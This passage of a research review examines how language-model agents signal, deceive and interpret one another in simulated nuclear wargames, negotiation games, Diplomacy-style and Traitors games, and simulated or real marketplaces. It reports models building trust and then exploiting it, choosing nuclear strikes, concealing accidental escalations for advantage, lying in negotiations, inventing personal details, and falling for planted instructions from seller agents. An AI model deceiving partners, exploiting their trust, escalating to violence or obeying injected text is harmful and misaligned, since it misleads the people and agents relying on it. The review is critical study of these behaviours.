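| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic gestures of restraint |
| 0 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Diplomatic protest, sanctions, border raids and, at the top, all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear warnings, deployments, a test explosion, a threat against the opponent's forces |
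| 450 | A tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 575 and 725 | A nuclear attack on a homeland base; several tactical strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities |
| 1000 | A nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

The side that chose the higher step gained territory, and it gained more when the gap was larger. A lead of 5 points won the game outright. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever was ahead at the deadline won.

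Both sides made all these decisions before either saw the other's signal or action for that turn. A false signal therefore could not mislead an opponent about the move it described, but it could change how the opponent interpreted later signals. When a model surprised its opponent, the opponent had misjudged the model's record or situation. In Shi and colleagues' games, by contrast, agents read announcements before acting, so a false announcement could mislead them about the move it described.

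### Signals compared with actions

An action counted as matching its signal if the two were within 50 points of each other. The last column shows how often opponents rated a model's signals highly credible.

| Model | Matched | Exceeded the signal | Fell short of it | Rated highly credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% |
| Claude | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% |
| Gemini | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% |

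These ratings followed the records fairly well, since opponents rated the least consistent model lowest. Gemini exceeded its signals about as often as it fell short of them, so an opponent had no steady bias to correct for.

Claude's consistency depended on how far it had escalated.

| Level of action | Matched | Fell short | Exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
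| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later. Claude's reasoning gives this reading some support. In one turn, Claude wrote that its opponent probably expected more restraint and that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

However, the way matches are measured exaggerates the contrast. The lower steps are close together, so a model that signals a diplomatic protest (3) and then launches raids across the border (50) counts as matching its signal. Between 175 and 950, a difference of even one step counts as a mismatch.

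The table also appears to group turns by the action Claude took rather than the level it signalled. If a model always signalled 300 and then chose 100 or 600 at random, all its low actions would fall short of its signals and all its high ones would exceed them, even though it had no strategy. A receiver needs to know how often Claude exceeded a signal of a given level, and the table does not show this. The figures also imply that only about 30 of Claude's roughly 190 actions were in the middle group and about a dozen in the highest.

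According to Payne's account, opponents failed to adapt to Claude's pattern, although every model could see its opponent's last five signals and actions side by side. GPT-5.2 did notice that Claude's actions went beyond its signals, but at one point attributed this to "poor self-calibration". An opponent that treats the overshooting as a mistake has no particular reason to expect it when the stakes are high. In addition, more than three quarters of Claude's actions were below 200, so the last five turns would often have shown mostly matches.

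The evidence that opponents did not learn is indirect because it comes from their written assessments and ratings. A better test would measure whether their forecasts of Claude's high-level actions improved during a game.

### Forecasts and their errors

Forecasts measure belief more directly than ratings do, because they name the action the model predicts. In the table, a positive bias means opponents did more than the model predicted.

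| Forecaster | Average error, in points | Average bias | Within 50 points | At least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 tended to expect too much restraint and Gemini too much aggression. An average error of 85 points is hard to judge alone, because it could equal a single nuclear step or nearly the whole range of conventional actions. Comparing the forecasts with a simple rule, such as expecting the opponent to repeat its last action, would show how much the models' reasoning added to their accuracy.

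### Restraint that opponents took for weakness

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and it lost all four it played against other models. It issued 241 conditional threats over the whole tournament, compared with Claude's 34, but often took much milder action than it had threatened. In one game, Claude correctly concluded that GPT-5.2 would back down under nuclear pressure, kept escalating and won.

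Payne argues that opponents exploited GPT-5.2 because they had learned to trust its passivity. Payne's evidence is that they rated its resolve highly credible 51% of the time, more often than any other model's. But this average includes games with deadlines, where the figure was 67%. In games without deadlines it was 43%, slightly below Claude's 46%.

The rating is also an odd measure of passivity, because the question in the prompt was whether the opponent followed through on its threats, so a model that makes threats and does nothing should score low. Shi and colleagues' trust scores had a similar problem.

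GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It won six of eight, and its median highest action rose from 175 to 900. The table shows four turns in which its opponents badly underestimated it.

| Scenario and turn | Forecaster | Forecast | What GPT-5.2 chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest over minerals, turn 15 of 15 | Claude | Major conventional attack (80) | Tactical nuclear strike (450) |
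| Military standoff, turn 11 of 12 | Claude | Nuclear test (250) | Threat against cities (850) |
| Threat to the regime, turn 19 of 20 | Gemini | All-out conventional war (100) | Several tactical strikes (725) |
| Fear of a first strike, turn 5 of 15 | Gemini | Threat against forces (350) | Final warning before a strategic strike (950) |

In the standoff, Claude led by 3.98 points and needed 5 to win outright. GPT-5.2 had recently made a nuclear threat without carrying it out, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". In the contest over minerals, Claude noted that GPT-5.2 had matched its signals perfectly for five turns and saw no reason for GPT-5.2 to change.

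Claude based its forecasts on GPT-5.2's behaviour in earlier turns, when GPT-5.2 could still gain from waiting. At the deadline, a losing side has nothing left to gain from waiting, and both sides knew when the deadline was. People in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment similarly trusted clean records.

In the game about a first strike, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" could hide preparations for a real strategic attack, but predicted only another threat. Payne treats such cases as ones in which a model gave a correct warning but failed to use it.

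The forecast alone does not prove that Gemini ignored the danger. A model that gives a threat a 70% chance and a strike a 30% chance should forecast the threat if it can name only one action. The warning should still affect what the model does, because even a 30% chance of a nuclear strike would justify precautions. Asking for probabilities would show whether Gemini ignored the danger or merely thought a strike was less likely than a threat.

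The deadline may not be the only reason GPT-5.2 changed. Each deadline was part of a particular scenario, and some of the scenarios included reasons for drastic action. In one, the models read that the side that struck first would probably survive. In another, they read that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without deadlines and lost all three with them, but it is impossible to tell from six games how much of that reversal came from the deadlines and how much from the rest of the scenario.

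### Accidents that only one side knew about

When a model chose an action at 125 or above, the program sometimes replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on whether the model had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. The program told the model that the escalation was an accident but showed the model's opponent only the higher action.

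Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games. The prompt invited the models to consider telling their opponents, but none ever explicitly said that an escalation had been unintended. The tournament therefore did not test whether an opponent would have believed such an explanation.

Some models saw an advantage in staying silent about accidents. After one accident, Claude reasoned that its opponent's ignorance might "provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". After another, Gemini decided that its opponent now thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to use this impression to secure its gains.

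An explanation would also have been hard to believe, because a state that had attacked deliberately would have had the same reason to call the attack an accident, and the opponent had no way to check. A state could have made its claim more credible by choosing a much lower step in the next turn, even though it would probably have lost territory. A deliberate attacker might still have done the same if its first move had gained enough.

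Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne compares this to the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. Judging by the match rates, actions exceeded signals about 105 times in the tournament. If those rates count actions after accidents, up to 46 of the 105 apparent betrayals may have been accidents.

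The program made receivers more likely to mistake accidents for deception. When an opponent's nuclear-level action went far beyond its signal, the program stored the event under the heading "significant past deceptions". A large accident would be stored there too, because the program compared the signal with the action the receiver saw. A receiver that called such an accident a deception was therefore repeating a label from its prompt.

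In at least one case, blaming the opponent's intentions was also reasonable. After an accident, Gemini wrote that Claude had gone beyond its stated intent in four of the last five turns. Even at the highest accident rate, the chance of four or more accidents in five turns is about 0.2%, so Gemini may have misread one move but judged Claude's general behaviour correctly.

### Who chose all-out nuclear war

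A model's action reached 1000, the highest step, three times in the tournament. Gemini chose 1000 once. The other two cases were in GPT-5.2's two games against Gemini in the table above, where GPT-5.2 chose 725 and 950 and the accident rule raised both actions to 1000.

Some descriptions of the tournament overlook this and say that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war or was willing to reach it. In the game where it chose 725, it had also signalled 725, but the recorded action is 1000, which makes its accurate signal look like a deception.

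A post on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, criticises the rule for only making actions more severe, when an ordinary error could also make a response weaker than intended. The post adds that both accidents ended the game at once, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain or retreat. Because accidental actions count in the totals, the models' own choices were less extreme than some of the headline figures suggest.

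The most quoted of these figures is that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games. Any action at 450 or above counts as use, including the threats at 850 and 950, in which no weapon goes off. According to the LessWrong post, such actions made up at most 11% of any model's choices. The two figures are compatible because a single such action puts a game in the 95%.

### Threats that rarely worked

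Opponents lowered their own level in the next turn after only 25% of the 268 actions at level 125 or above. Payne's online summary and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both apply this figure to tactical nuclear use, but most of the 268 actions were warnings, deployments and other steps short of actual use. For actions at level 450 or above, the figure is 18% by one count and 14% (4 of 28 cases) by another.

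Conditional threats did no better. Opponents lowered their level after 77 of 285, or 27%.

These numbers do not show that the threats had no effect. If opponents lowered their level only 10% of the time after ordinary actions, 25% after threats would be a sizeable improvement. If they did so 40% of the time, the threats would have made matters worse. A threat can also work by stopping an opponent from going higher, but an opponent that stays at the same level is counted here as undeterred.

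### Why nobody conceded

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times (6.9% of choices).

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that training texts are partly responsible. Classic works on nuclear strategy mostly discuss threats and resolve, and relatively few explain how to end a war or accept a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing it. A model trained on these statements might treat nuclear threats as normal. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the large differences between the three models, which presumably learned from many of the same texts.

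The rules and prompts made concessions unattractive too. The side on the lower step lost territory, and territory decided the winner. In one scenario, the prompt warned that backing down "will be interpreted as strategic weakness" and would cause allies to defect, so the models had read in advance how an opponent would interpret restraint. In another game, Claude wrote that every rival worldwide would notice if it backed down, an argument that the scenarios had supplied.

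Restraint did not always invite attack. GPT-5.2 played the scenario about allies against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond a nuclear warning. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini escalated to a threat against cities within 16 turns.

Accepting a reassurance could also harm the agent that accepted it. In a game about a first strike, the prompt described the enemy as preparing to launch. Claude noted that the intelligence had significant gaps and opened by returning its forces to their starting positions. Gemini de-escalated in response, after which Claude gradually escalated and won by the maximum margin. Claude's opening gave up some territory, but not enough to prove that Claude would stay peaceful.

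Claude also recognised the kind of spiral that Jervis described, and once chose to de-escalate because of it. In a game against itself, it understood the opponent's fear and called the situation an extremely dangerous spiral, but still put its reputation first and launched several tactical nuclear strikes.

### Personalities supplied by the prompt

The prompts described one leader as cautious and worried about looking weak, and the other as cunning, dramatic and "unpredictable", with a high tolerance for risk. Each side also received an intelligence report on its opponent, and the one given to the cautious leader described the rival's risk tolerance as "dangerously high".

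This makes some of the models' judgements of one another less impressive than they look. In the third turn of one game, GPT-5.2 described Gemini as erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk, in words that closely follow the report. In the first turn of a game against itself, Claude wrote about its "unpredictable reputation" before it had done anything.

Each model played both leaders and reportedly behaved in its own distinctive way in either role. If so, the leaders' personalities cannot explain all the differences between models. The personalities still make it hard to tell whether a receiver based its belief on its opponent's actions or on the prompt's description of that opponent.

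The experimenter also decided what the models remembered. Ordinary signals and actions disappeared after five turns, while large nuclear betrayals stayed and lost about 15% of their weight each turn, leaving about 20% after ten turns. The design imitates people's tendency to remember shocks, so slow forgiveness in these games may come from the memory system rather than the models.

Panda and Reddie praise the multi-turn design but warn against treating the results as evidence about human crises. Military planners use wargames to learn how people make decisions under pressure, whereas a game between language models shows only how those models behave. When the question is how AI agents interpret one another, this objection matters less than the small number of games and the leading prompts.

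### Newer models without an opponent

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than those in the tournament. Each prompt asked a single question about nuclear policy and offered a fixed set of answers. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the state and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times.

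In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time, and it was also the most likely to choose no escalation (58%). Models seem much less inclined to use nuclear weapons when answering a single question than the tournament's headlines suggest, though a long game gives them many more opportunities.

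The wording affected the results here too. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a nuclear strike was possible. Seven of the eight chose these options most often when advising North Korea. Both results add to the doubts about how much of the tournament's escalation came from its prompts.

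These questions help show how predictable a model can be, though they do not test interpretation because no opponent sends signals. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. If a model chooses the same action in four out of five identical situations, even an opponent that knows everything about it will mispredict its action one time in five. Some forecasting errors in a wargame may therefore come from randomness in the sender rather than poor judgement in the receiver.

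### Earlier wargames and attempts to reduce escalation

Concern about models escalating crises goes back to a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), eight copies of one model led eight countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 kinds of action. The researchers tested five models, and all were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, escalated the most.

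Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses changed with the details of the scenario.

Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera and colleagues' game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, to test whether simple changes would reduce escalation. One change lowered the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. The others added fewer than 50 words to the prompt. They ran each version ten times and gave more severe actions higher scores.

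| Version | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Advice about escalation | less than 1 point lower | 8% |
| Private planning about risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Private thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The advice told agents that adversaries might find their weapons threatening and misinterpret their actions, which is close to Jervis's argument. It had much less effect than asking each agent to write down ways to de-escalate. The agents took about six nuclear actions over the ten runs of the original version, and none with the de-escalation prompt.

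Requiring models to write before they act is unlikely to be enough to prevent escalation. The models in Payne's tournament wrote a reflection and assessed the risk of miscalculation every turn, and they still escalated. The instruction to think specifically about de-escalation may explain the different results, although the models and games also differed.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show only that a user can make one small model choose milder actions. The score does not measure whether the agents understood one another better, and an agent that ignored a real attack would score well. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their game did not measure whether nations achieved their other aims.

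All eight nations also used the same model and the same prompt, so no restrained agent faced an aggressive one. In the tournament's games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 showed restraint against aggressive opponents and lost every time. Giving the de-escalation prompt to only some of the nations would show whether it prevents wars or just makes the agents that follow it easier to exploit.

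## Negotiation, games of deception and agent marketplaces

In Payne's tournament, each side sent one signal per turn and saw the other's only after both had acted. Agents that negotiate can ask what a message means before they act on it. This lets them correct a misreading, but they also have more statements to remember and carry out, so an agreement can fail even if nobody lied.

### Two agents and one supply

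*Grounding* is the process by which speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough for their current purpose. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) tested it with a game in which two agents buy resources such as wood and stone from a common supply. Each agent has private projects that turn certain combinations of resources into points, for example 3 wood and 2 stone into 50 points.

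The agents exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. If together they ask for more of any resource than the supply holds, which the researchers call an *overdraw*, both earn nothing in that round. Suppose the supply holds 10 stone and the agents agree that one will take 6 and the other 4. If the second agent asks for 5 instead, their requests exceed the supply by one stone and neither agent earns anything that round.

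The researchers measured conflict by dividing the highest total the pair could earn by the sum of what each could earn with the whole supply to itself. A ratio of 1 means both agents can get their best result at once. They paired Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash with themselves and with one another in 720 four-round games. They used only scenarios that every model had solved alone, with full information, on a single attempt.

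They also ran games without messages, in which each model played a copy of itself. The table compares these with the games in which copies could talk.

| Conflict ratio | Rounds without an overdraw, no talk | With talk | Share of the best total earned, no talk | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 21.8% | 69.5% | 18.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.8 | 33.0% | 81.2% | 29.0% | 75.3% |
| 1.0 (no conflict) | 61.5% | 91.2% | 56.8% | 87.2% |

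Talk helped mostly by preventing overdraws, and only slightly improved the plans the agents carried out. Because an overdrawn round earns nothing, dividing the share earned by the share of rounds without an overdraw gives the average result in those rounds. At a ratio of 0.5, this average was about 83% of the best total without talk and 91% with it. At a ratio of 1, it was 92% and 96%.

Yao and colleagues emphasise that pairs often missed the best total. Copies that could talk reached it in 70% of rounds with no conflict, but in only 33% with strong conflict. The low figure is weak evidence of misunderstanding. In these scenarios, each agent could earn the same amount alone, so a ratio of 0.5 means that the pair's best total is about what one agent could earn with the whole supply. A plan that gives one agent everything and the other nothing would therefore be close to the best, and an agent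 that rejects it may still have understood it.

The agents could have shared the gains by taking turns, but the first to give way would have had to believe a promise about a later round. A different agent earned the higher reward in the next round only 16.3% of the time, and the higher reward alternated through all four rounds in 2.2% of cases.

The failures without conflict are harder to explain by self-interest. The researchers also rule out poor individual reasoning because each model had solved every scenario alone. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a model that solves a problem only half the time has an even chance of passing a one-attempt test.

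### Repair, and what full information changed

Unlike a misread move between two tit-for-tat players, an overdraw did not set off a series of failures. In the round after an overdraw, the agents earned points 83.3% of the time, close to the 84.3% of all rounds without an overdraw. They almost never repeated the purchases that had failed.

The agents were less likely to correct a mediocre result. In 339 rounds, a pair had an earlier result to improve on but again earned less than it could have. The agents had repeated their purchases in 29.2% of these rounds. An agent saw its partner's reward only if the partner disclosed it, so a mediocre plan could look like a success.

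A longer shared history had mixed effects. When one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds, the share of rounds at the best total fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini, while Claude improved slightly. Qwen also improved when there was no conflict, because it had tended to get stuck on an early plan that both agents remembered.

The researchers tested whether missing information caused the failures by showing both agents all the projects before they talked. They used GPT-5 mini and Qwen, which they call the weakest mixed pair under strong conflict, although their results show that the pair of Qwen and Claude did worse. Another language model labelled the misunderstandings and the abandoned agreements, and its labels agreed only moderately with human annotators' labels.

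| Measure | Projects private | Projects shown to both |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with an overdraw | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Share of the best total earned | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Rounds at the best total | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Rounds with a mistaken view of the partner's situation | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Rounds with an abandoned agreement | 14.8% | 13.8% |
| Mediocre plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |

Misunderstandings about projects almost disappeared, but the agents abandoned agreements about as often as before. An agent can therefore understand its partner's needs and still be wrong to rely on the partner's promises.

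### Agreements that agents dropped

Across all 720 games, the judge found abandoned agreements in 17.1% of rounds. The rate was 41.7% in overdrawn rounds, which implies about 12.5% in the others. Most abandoned agreements therefore did not lead to an overdraw, and a partner looking only at its score would often not have detected them.

Yao and colleagues describe two ways this happened. In some cases, which they call *proposer amnesia*, the agent that had proposed a division worked out a new one when it was time to buy, without referring to its own proposal. In others, an agent proposed a plan, its partner accepted, and the proposer then switched to purchases that offered it a higher reward.

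The researchers suggest that the models fail to connect the words of an agreement with the quantities they later choose. This fits the amnesia cases well, but switching to a more rewarding plan looks more like ordinary defection. The researchers leave separating the two to future work. A receiver also has difficulty telling them apart, since both produce a broken promise. The difference matters because a reminder of the agreed quantities might help a forgetful partner but would not remove a selfish partner's motive.

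Agents also sometimes accepted a division before they knew enough to judge it. In the first round of games with fixed projects, they exactly followed 20.4% of explicit proposals, which usually came in the first message. About 60% of the proposals they followed led to the best total, but these percentages could come from as few as 10 followed proposals out of 49.

### Drifting into the partner's role

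A long conversation can also change whose interests an agent seems to represent. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied agents that drop their assigned role and mirror their partner. In one example, an agent booking a room for a customer began to speak like the hotel's staff and proposed a package. The hotel's agent did not correct it and accepted the proposal.

The study paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three versions of the seller's, for a total of 66 configurations. The agents held more than 2,500 conversations about hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, as well as some medical consultations. Both sides were told to maximise their own score, and neither was told to mislead.

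Echoing rates in the sales conversations ranged from about 5% to 70%, depending on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64–73% of conversations in every sales setting, and GPT-5 in 2–10%. GPT-4o's rate varied much more between settings, from 17% when buying supplies to 58% when buying a car. Models that reasoned before answering echoed only slightly less than models that didn't (32.8% versus 37.7%), and more reasoning made no further difference.

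On average, echoing began after seven or eight turns. A direct instruction to represent only the customer's interests did not eliminate it. Requiring each agent to state its role in a separate field of every reply was more effective, reducing echoing to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models tested. Some of the remaining cases may be misclassified, because the language model that judged the conversations disagreed with human reviewers about 9% of the time.

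Echoing weakens reassurances in two ways, although the experiment measured agents' roles, not their beliefs or whether they kept promises. First, if a customer's agent truthfully says at the start that it won't pay more than $200 a night but later adopts the hotel's point of view, its statement no longer predicts what it will accept. Second, the agent may say friendly things that belong to its partner's role. If it tells the hotel "we want you to have a comfortable stay", the hotel learns nothing about what the customer intends.

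A completed deal does not reveal whether echoing occurred. Shekkizhar and colleagues report that 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, but they looked for echoing only in those conversations, so their results cannot show whether echoing makes a deal more or less likely.

### Alliances that bind nobody

Misunderstandings matter even more when some partners intend to mislead. The best-known early test was the board game Diplomacy, in which players form and break alliances. In 2022, a Meta research team reported that its program Cicero had reached human-level play by combining a language model with strategic reasoning. *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, a 2024 paper by Wongkamjan and colleagues, reassessed Cicero.

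*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites that reassessment for the view that success at Diplomacy depends more on planning than on coordination with other players. If so, Cicero's victories are poor evidence that it interpreted promises well. O'Neill and colleagues therefore designed a simpler conquest game that relies more on negotiation.

Four players compete for 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. They can see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages, in which it can offer a truce, information or troops. Nothing enforces these deals. Forty people played 82 games, each against three language-model agents, and the researchers replayed the same starting positions with agents only.

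In one game between agents, Yellow appeared to forgive Blue for a betrayal. Blue accepted the renewed alliance and sent support, which Yellow used before betraying Blue and winning. Yellow's forgiveness was a false reassurance, and Yellow gave up almost nothing by offering it.

Agents kept 70.2% of their agreements and people kept 65.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The paper's claim that people are significantly less reliable holds only in comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%. These figures may also exaggerate how far a promise can be relied on, because a player that promises not to attack counts as having kept its word even if it never had a reason to attack.

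Gemini's record shows why honesty and reliability need separate measurements. Judging by its private reasoning, it sent a deceptive message in 31.2% of its negotiations, compared with 20.2% for the average agent, yet it kept more of its agreements. A player can hide its goal while honouring a truce, so a partner that discovered one lie could be wrong to assume that every promise was worthless.

Adding an instruction to deceive when necessary raised the share of negotiations with deceptive messages from 21.1% to 83.0%, but the share of agreements kept fell only from 70.6% to 62.2%. The agent's win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. This is consistent with other agents believing the lies, but the researchers did not measure belief, and the instruction may also have changed how the agent played.

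Agents that lied won only about three more games in 162 than agents that bargained hard. Agents told to demand better terms won 30.9% of games, as did agents told to seek more support from opponents. Without any negotiation, the win rate was 12.3%, so refusing to listen to anyone would have been a poor defence against deception.

Agents may have been easy to bargain with because they agreed so readily. They closed a deal in 94.0% of their negotiations, compared with either 73.5% or 83.5% for people (the paper gives both figures). People also promised troops less often, 0.06 times per deal compared with 0.38 for agents. People won 41.5% of their games, while the average agent in the same positions won 22.0% and Gemini won 44.6%. Since Gemini won about as often as people did while accepting offers more readily, tougher negotiation can't fully explain why people won more often than the average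 agent.

### Finding the traitors

In *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025), ten agents play a game in which three are secretly traitors and the seven faithful must work out who is lying. Each night the traitors remove a faithful agent. Each day everyone talks and then votes to remove a suspect. The faithful win by removing all the traitors, and the traitors win once they are at least as numerous as the faithful.

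All ten agents in a game used the same model, and each model played ten games.

| Model | Traitors who survived | Faithful agents' votes that named a traitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 10% |

GPT-4o's faithful agents voted for traitors far less often than they would have by voting at random. On the first day, a faithful agent can vote for eight others, three of whom are traitors, so a random vote names a traitor 37.5% of the time. If the group removes a faithful agent that day, the chance rises to 50% on the next. The discussion seems to have led GPT-4o's agents to vote for innocent players.

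Curvo suggests that AI agents' ability to deceive may grow faster than their ability to detect deception. The results cannot establish this, because the two figures in each row largely describe the same votes. Traitors may survive because they lie well or because the other agents are poor judges. Putting GPT-4o traitors among DeepSeek agents, and vice versa, would separate these explanations. Curvo calls the results preliminary, and three older models are too few to show a trend.

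### Sellers' claims in a simulated market

A buying agent faces a more familiar version of the problem when a seller describes its own goods. According to the announcement of Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, researchers cannot safely study manipulation and consumer welfare in live markets. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) therefore built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which some language-model agents represent customers and others represent restaurants or contractors. The customers, businesses and payments are all artificial.

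A customer might want certain dishes and outdoor seating. Its agent searches for businesses, questions their agents and pays for one offer. The customer's payoff is

payoff = value if the order meets every requirement, or 0 if it does not − price paid.

The researchers valued an order that meets every requirement at twice the average price of the requested items. If the items cost $20 on average, the order is worth $40. Paying $20 for it leaves the customer $20 better off, while paying $20 at a restaurant without outdoor seating loses $20. A buyer whose only alternative is to buy nothing should therefore buy only if the seller's claim to have outdoor seating is more than 50% likely to be true.

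Conversation could supply useful information in this market. When the search tool gave each buyer the three best-matching businesses, agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total payoff. They did better than a rule that picked randomly among businesses meeting every requirement, so they must also have used prices well.

In a separate test, some businesses tried to manipulate the buyers. They claimed awards they had not won, invented thousands of satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Others inserted text disguised as instructions to the buyer's agent. Agents fell for scams, according to an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025). The monitor classifies the study as research, not an incident, because the experiment harmed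 nobody.

Fake awards and planted instructions lead to different mistakes. An award doesn't affect an order's price or whether it meets the customer's requirements, so under the payoff formula, a buyer that chose a restaurant for its award would be wrong even if the award were real. A buyer that obeys a planted instruction has misjudged who wrote the text, which is different from believing a false claim. An agent that resists both tactics might still believe a plausible lie about something the customer needs, such as outdoor seating.

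Bansal and colleagues also found that every model acting as a buyer strongly favoured the first offer it received. This left little room for checking and made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total payoff fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. As in the inspection game, senders have more reason to lie when the receiver rarely checks.

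### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) involved real transactions. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Claude agents advertised and haggled on the company's messaging platform without consulting the people they represented. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

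The conversations show how an honest description can affect a price. One seller's agent disclosed that a folding bicycle was about ten years old and needed some work, and suggested $75. The buyer's agent used these faults to argue for a lower price, and they settled on $65. The buyer had good reason to believe the description because it went against the seller's interest.

Other statements were invented. While arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, an agent said it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person online. The outing went ahead, so the offer was real even though the personal detail was false.

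The market gives little evidence about how agents handle dishonest sellers. Anthropic did not make it especially competitive or adversarial and reports no test of false claims. The participants were also colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, so a seller who misdescribed something could expect the buyer to find out. Strangers trading online might not have the same reason to be honest.

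Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in which the agreed deals were not carried out. Two of them mixed Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more on average than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences may reflect better bargaining rather than better judgement of what the other side said.

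The people involved did not seem to notice. They rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, and of the 28 who were represented by each model in a different mixed market, 11 preferred their results from Haiku. Owners might not complain if their agent accepted bad terms because it believed a misleading statement, so satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to find such errors.

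### Failure counts from multi-agent software

Researchers have also examined records of agents working together on tasks such as writing software. The most widely used collection comes from Cemri and colleagues' *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *ToMAS* (2026), it contains 1,642 annotated records from seven frameworks (software packages for building teams of agents). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists AutoGen, ChatDev and CrewAI among these frameworks.

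Cemri and colleagues sort failures into 14 kinds under three headings: system design, checking of finished work, and *inter-agent misalignment*. *ToMAS* defines the last as agents failing to coordinate because they do not correctly track, interpret or respond to one another's roles, knowledge or intentions. This is much broader than misplaced trust, since it covers an agent that never receives a necessary fact as well as one that misunderstands a promise.

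*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies these categories to records of its own system and puts inter-agent misalignment at 32.3%. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8 percentage points of that, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 and withholding information for 0.8. None of these figures measures how often an agent believed a false assurance or rejected a true one. The agents in such systems usually share a goal, so they have less reason to deceive one another than a buyer and a seller do.

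The counts depend on who assigns the labels. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) notes that a language model labelled the records in Cemri and colleagues' collection. A model that tends to miss unkept promises when playing a game might also miss them when reading a transcript.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a more specific set of categories for communication, but it examines only conversations that ended in a wrong answer. Without successful conversations for comparison, readers can't tell whether a given misunderstanding makes failure more likely. According to the paper, the categories also still need testing in deployed systems.
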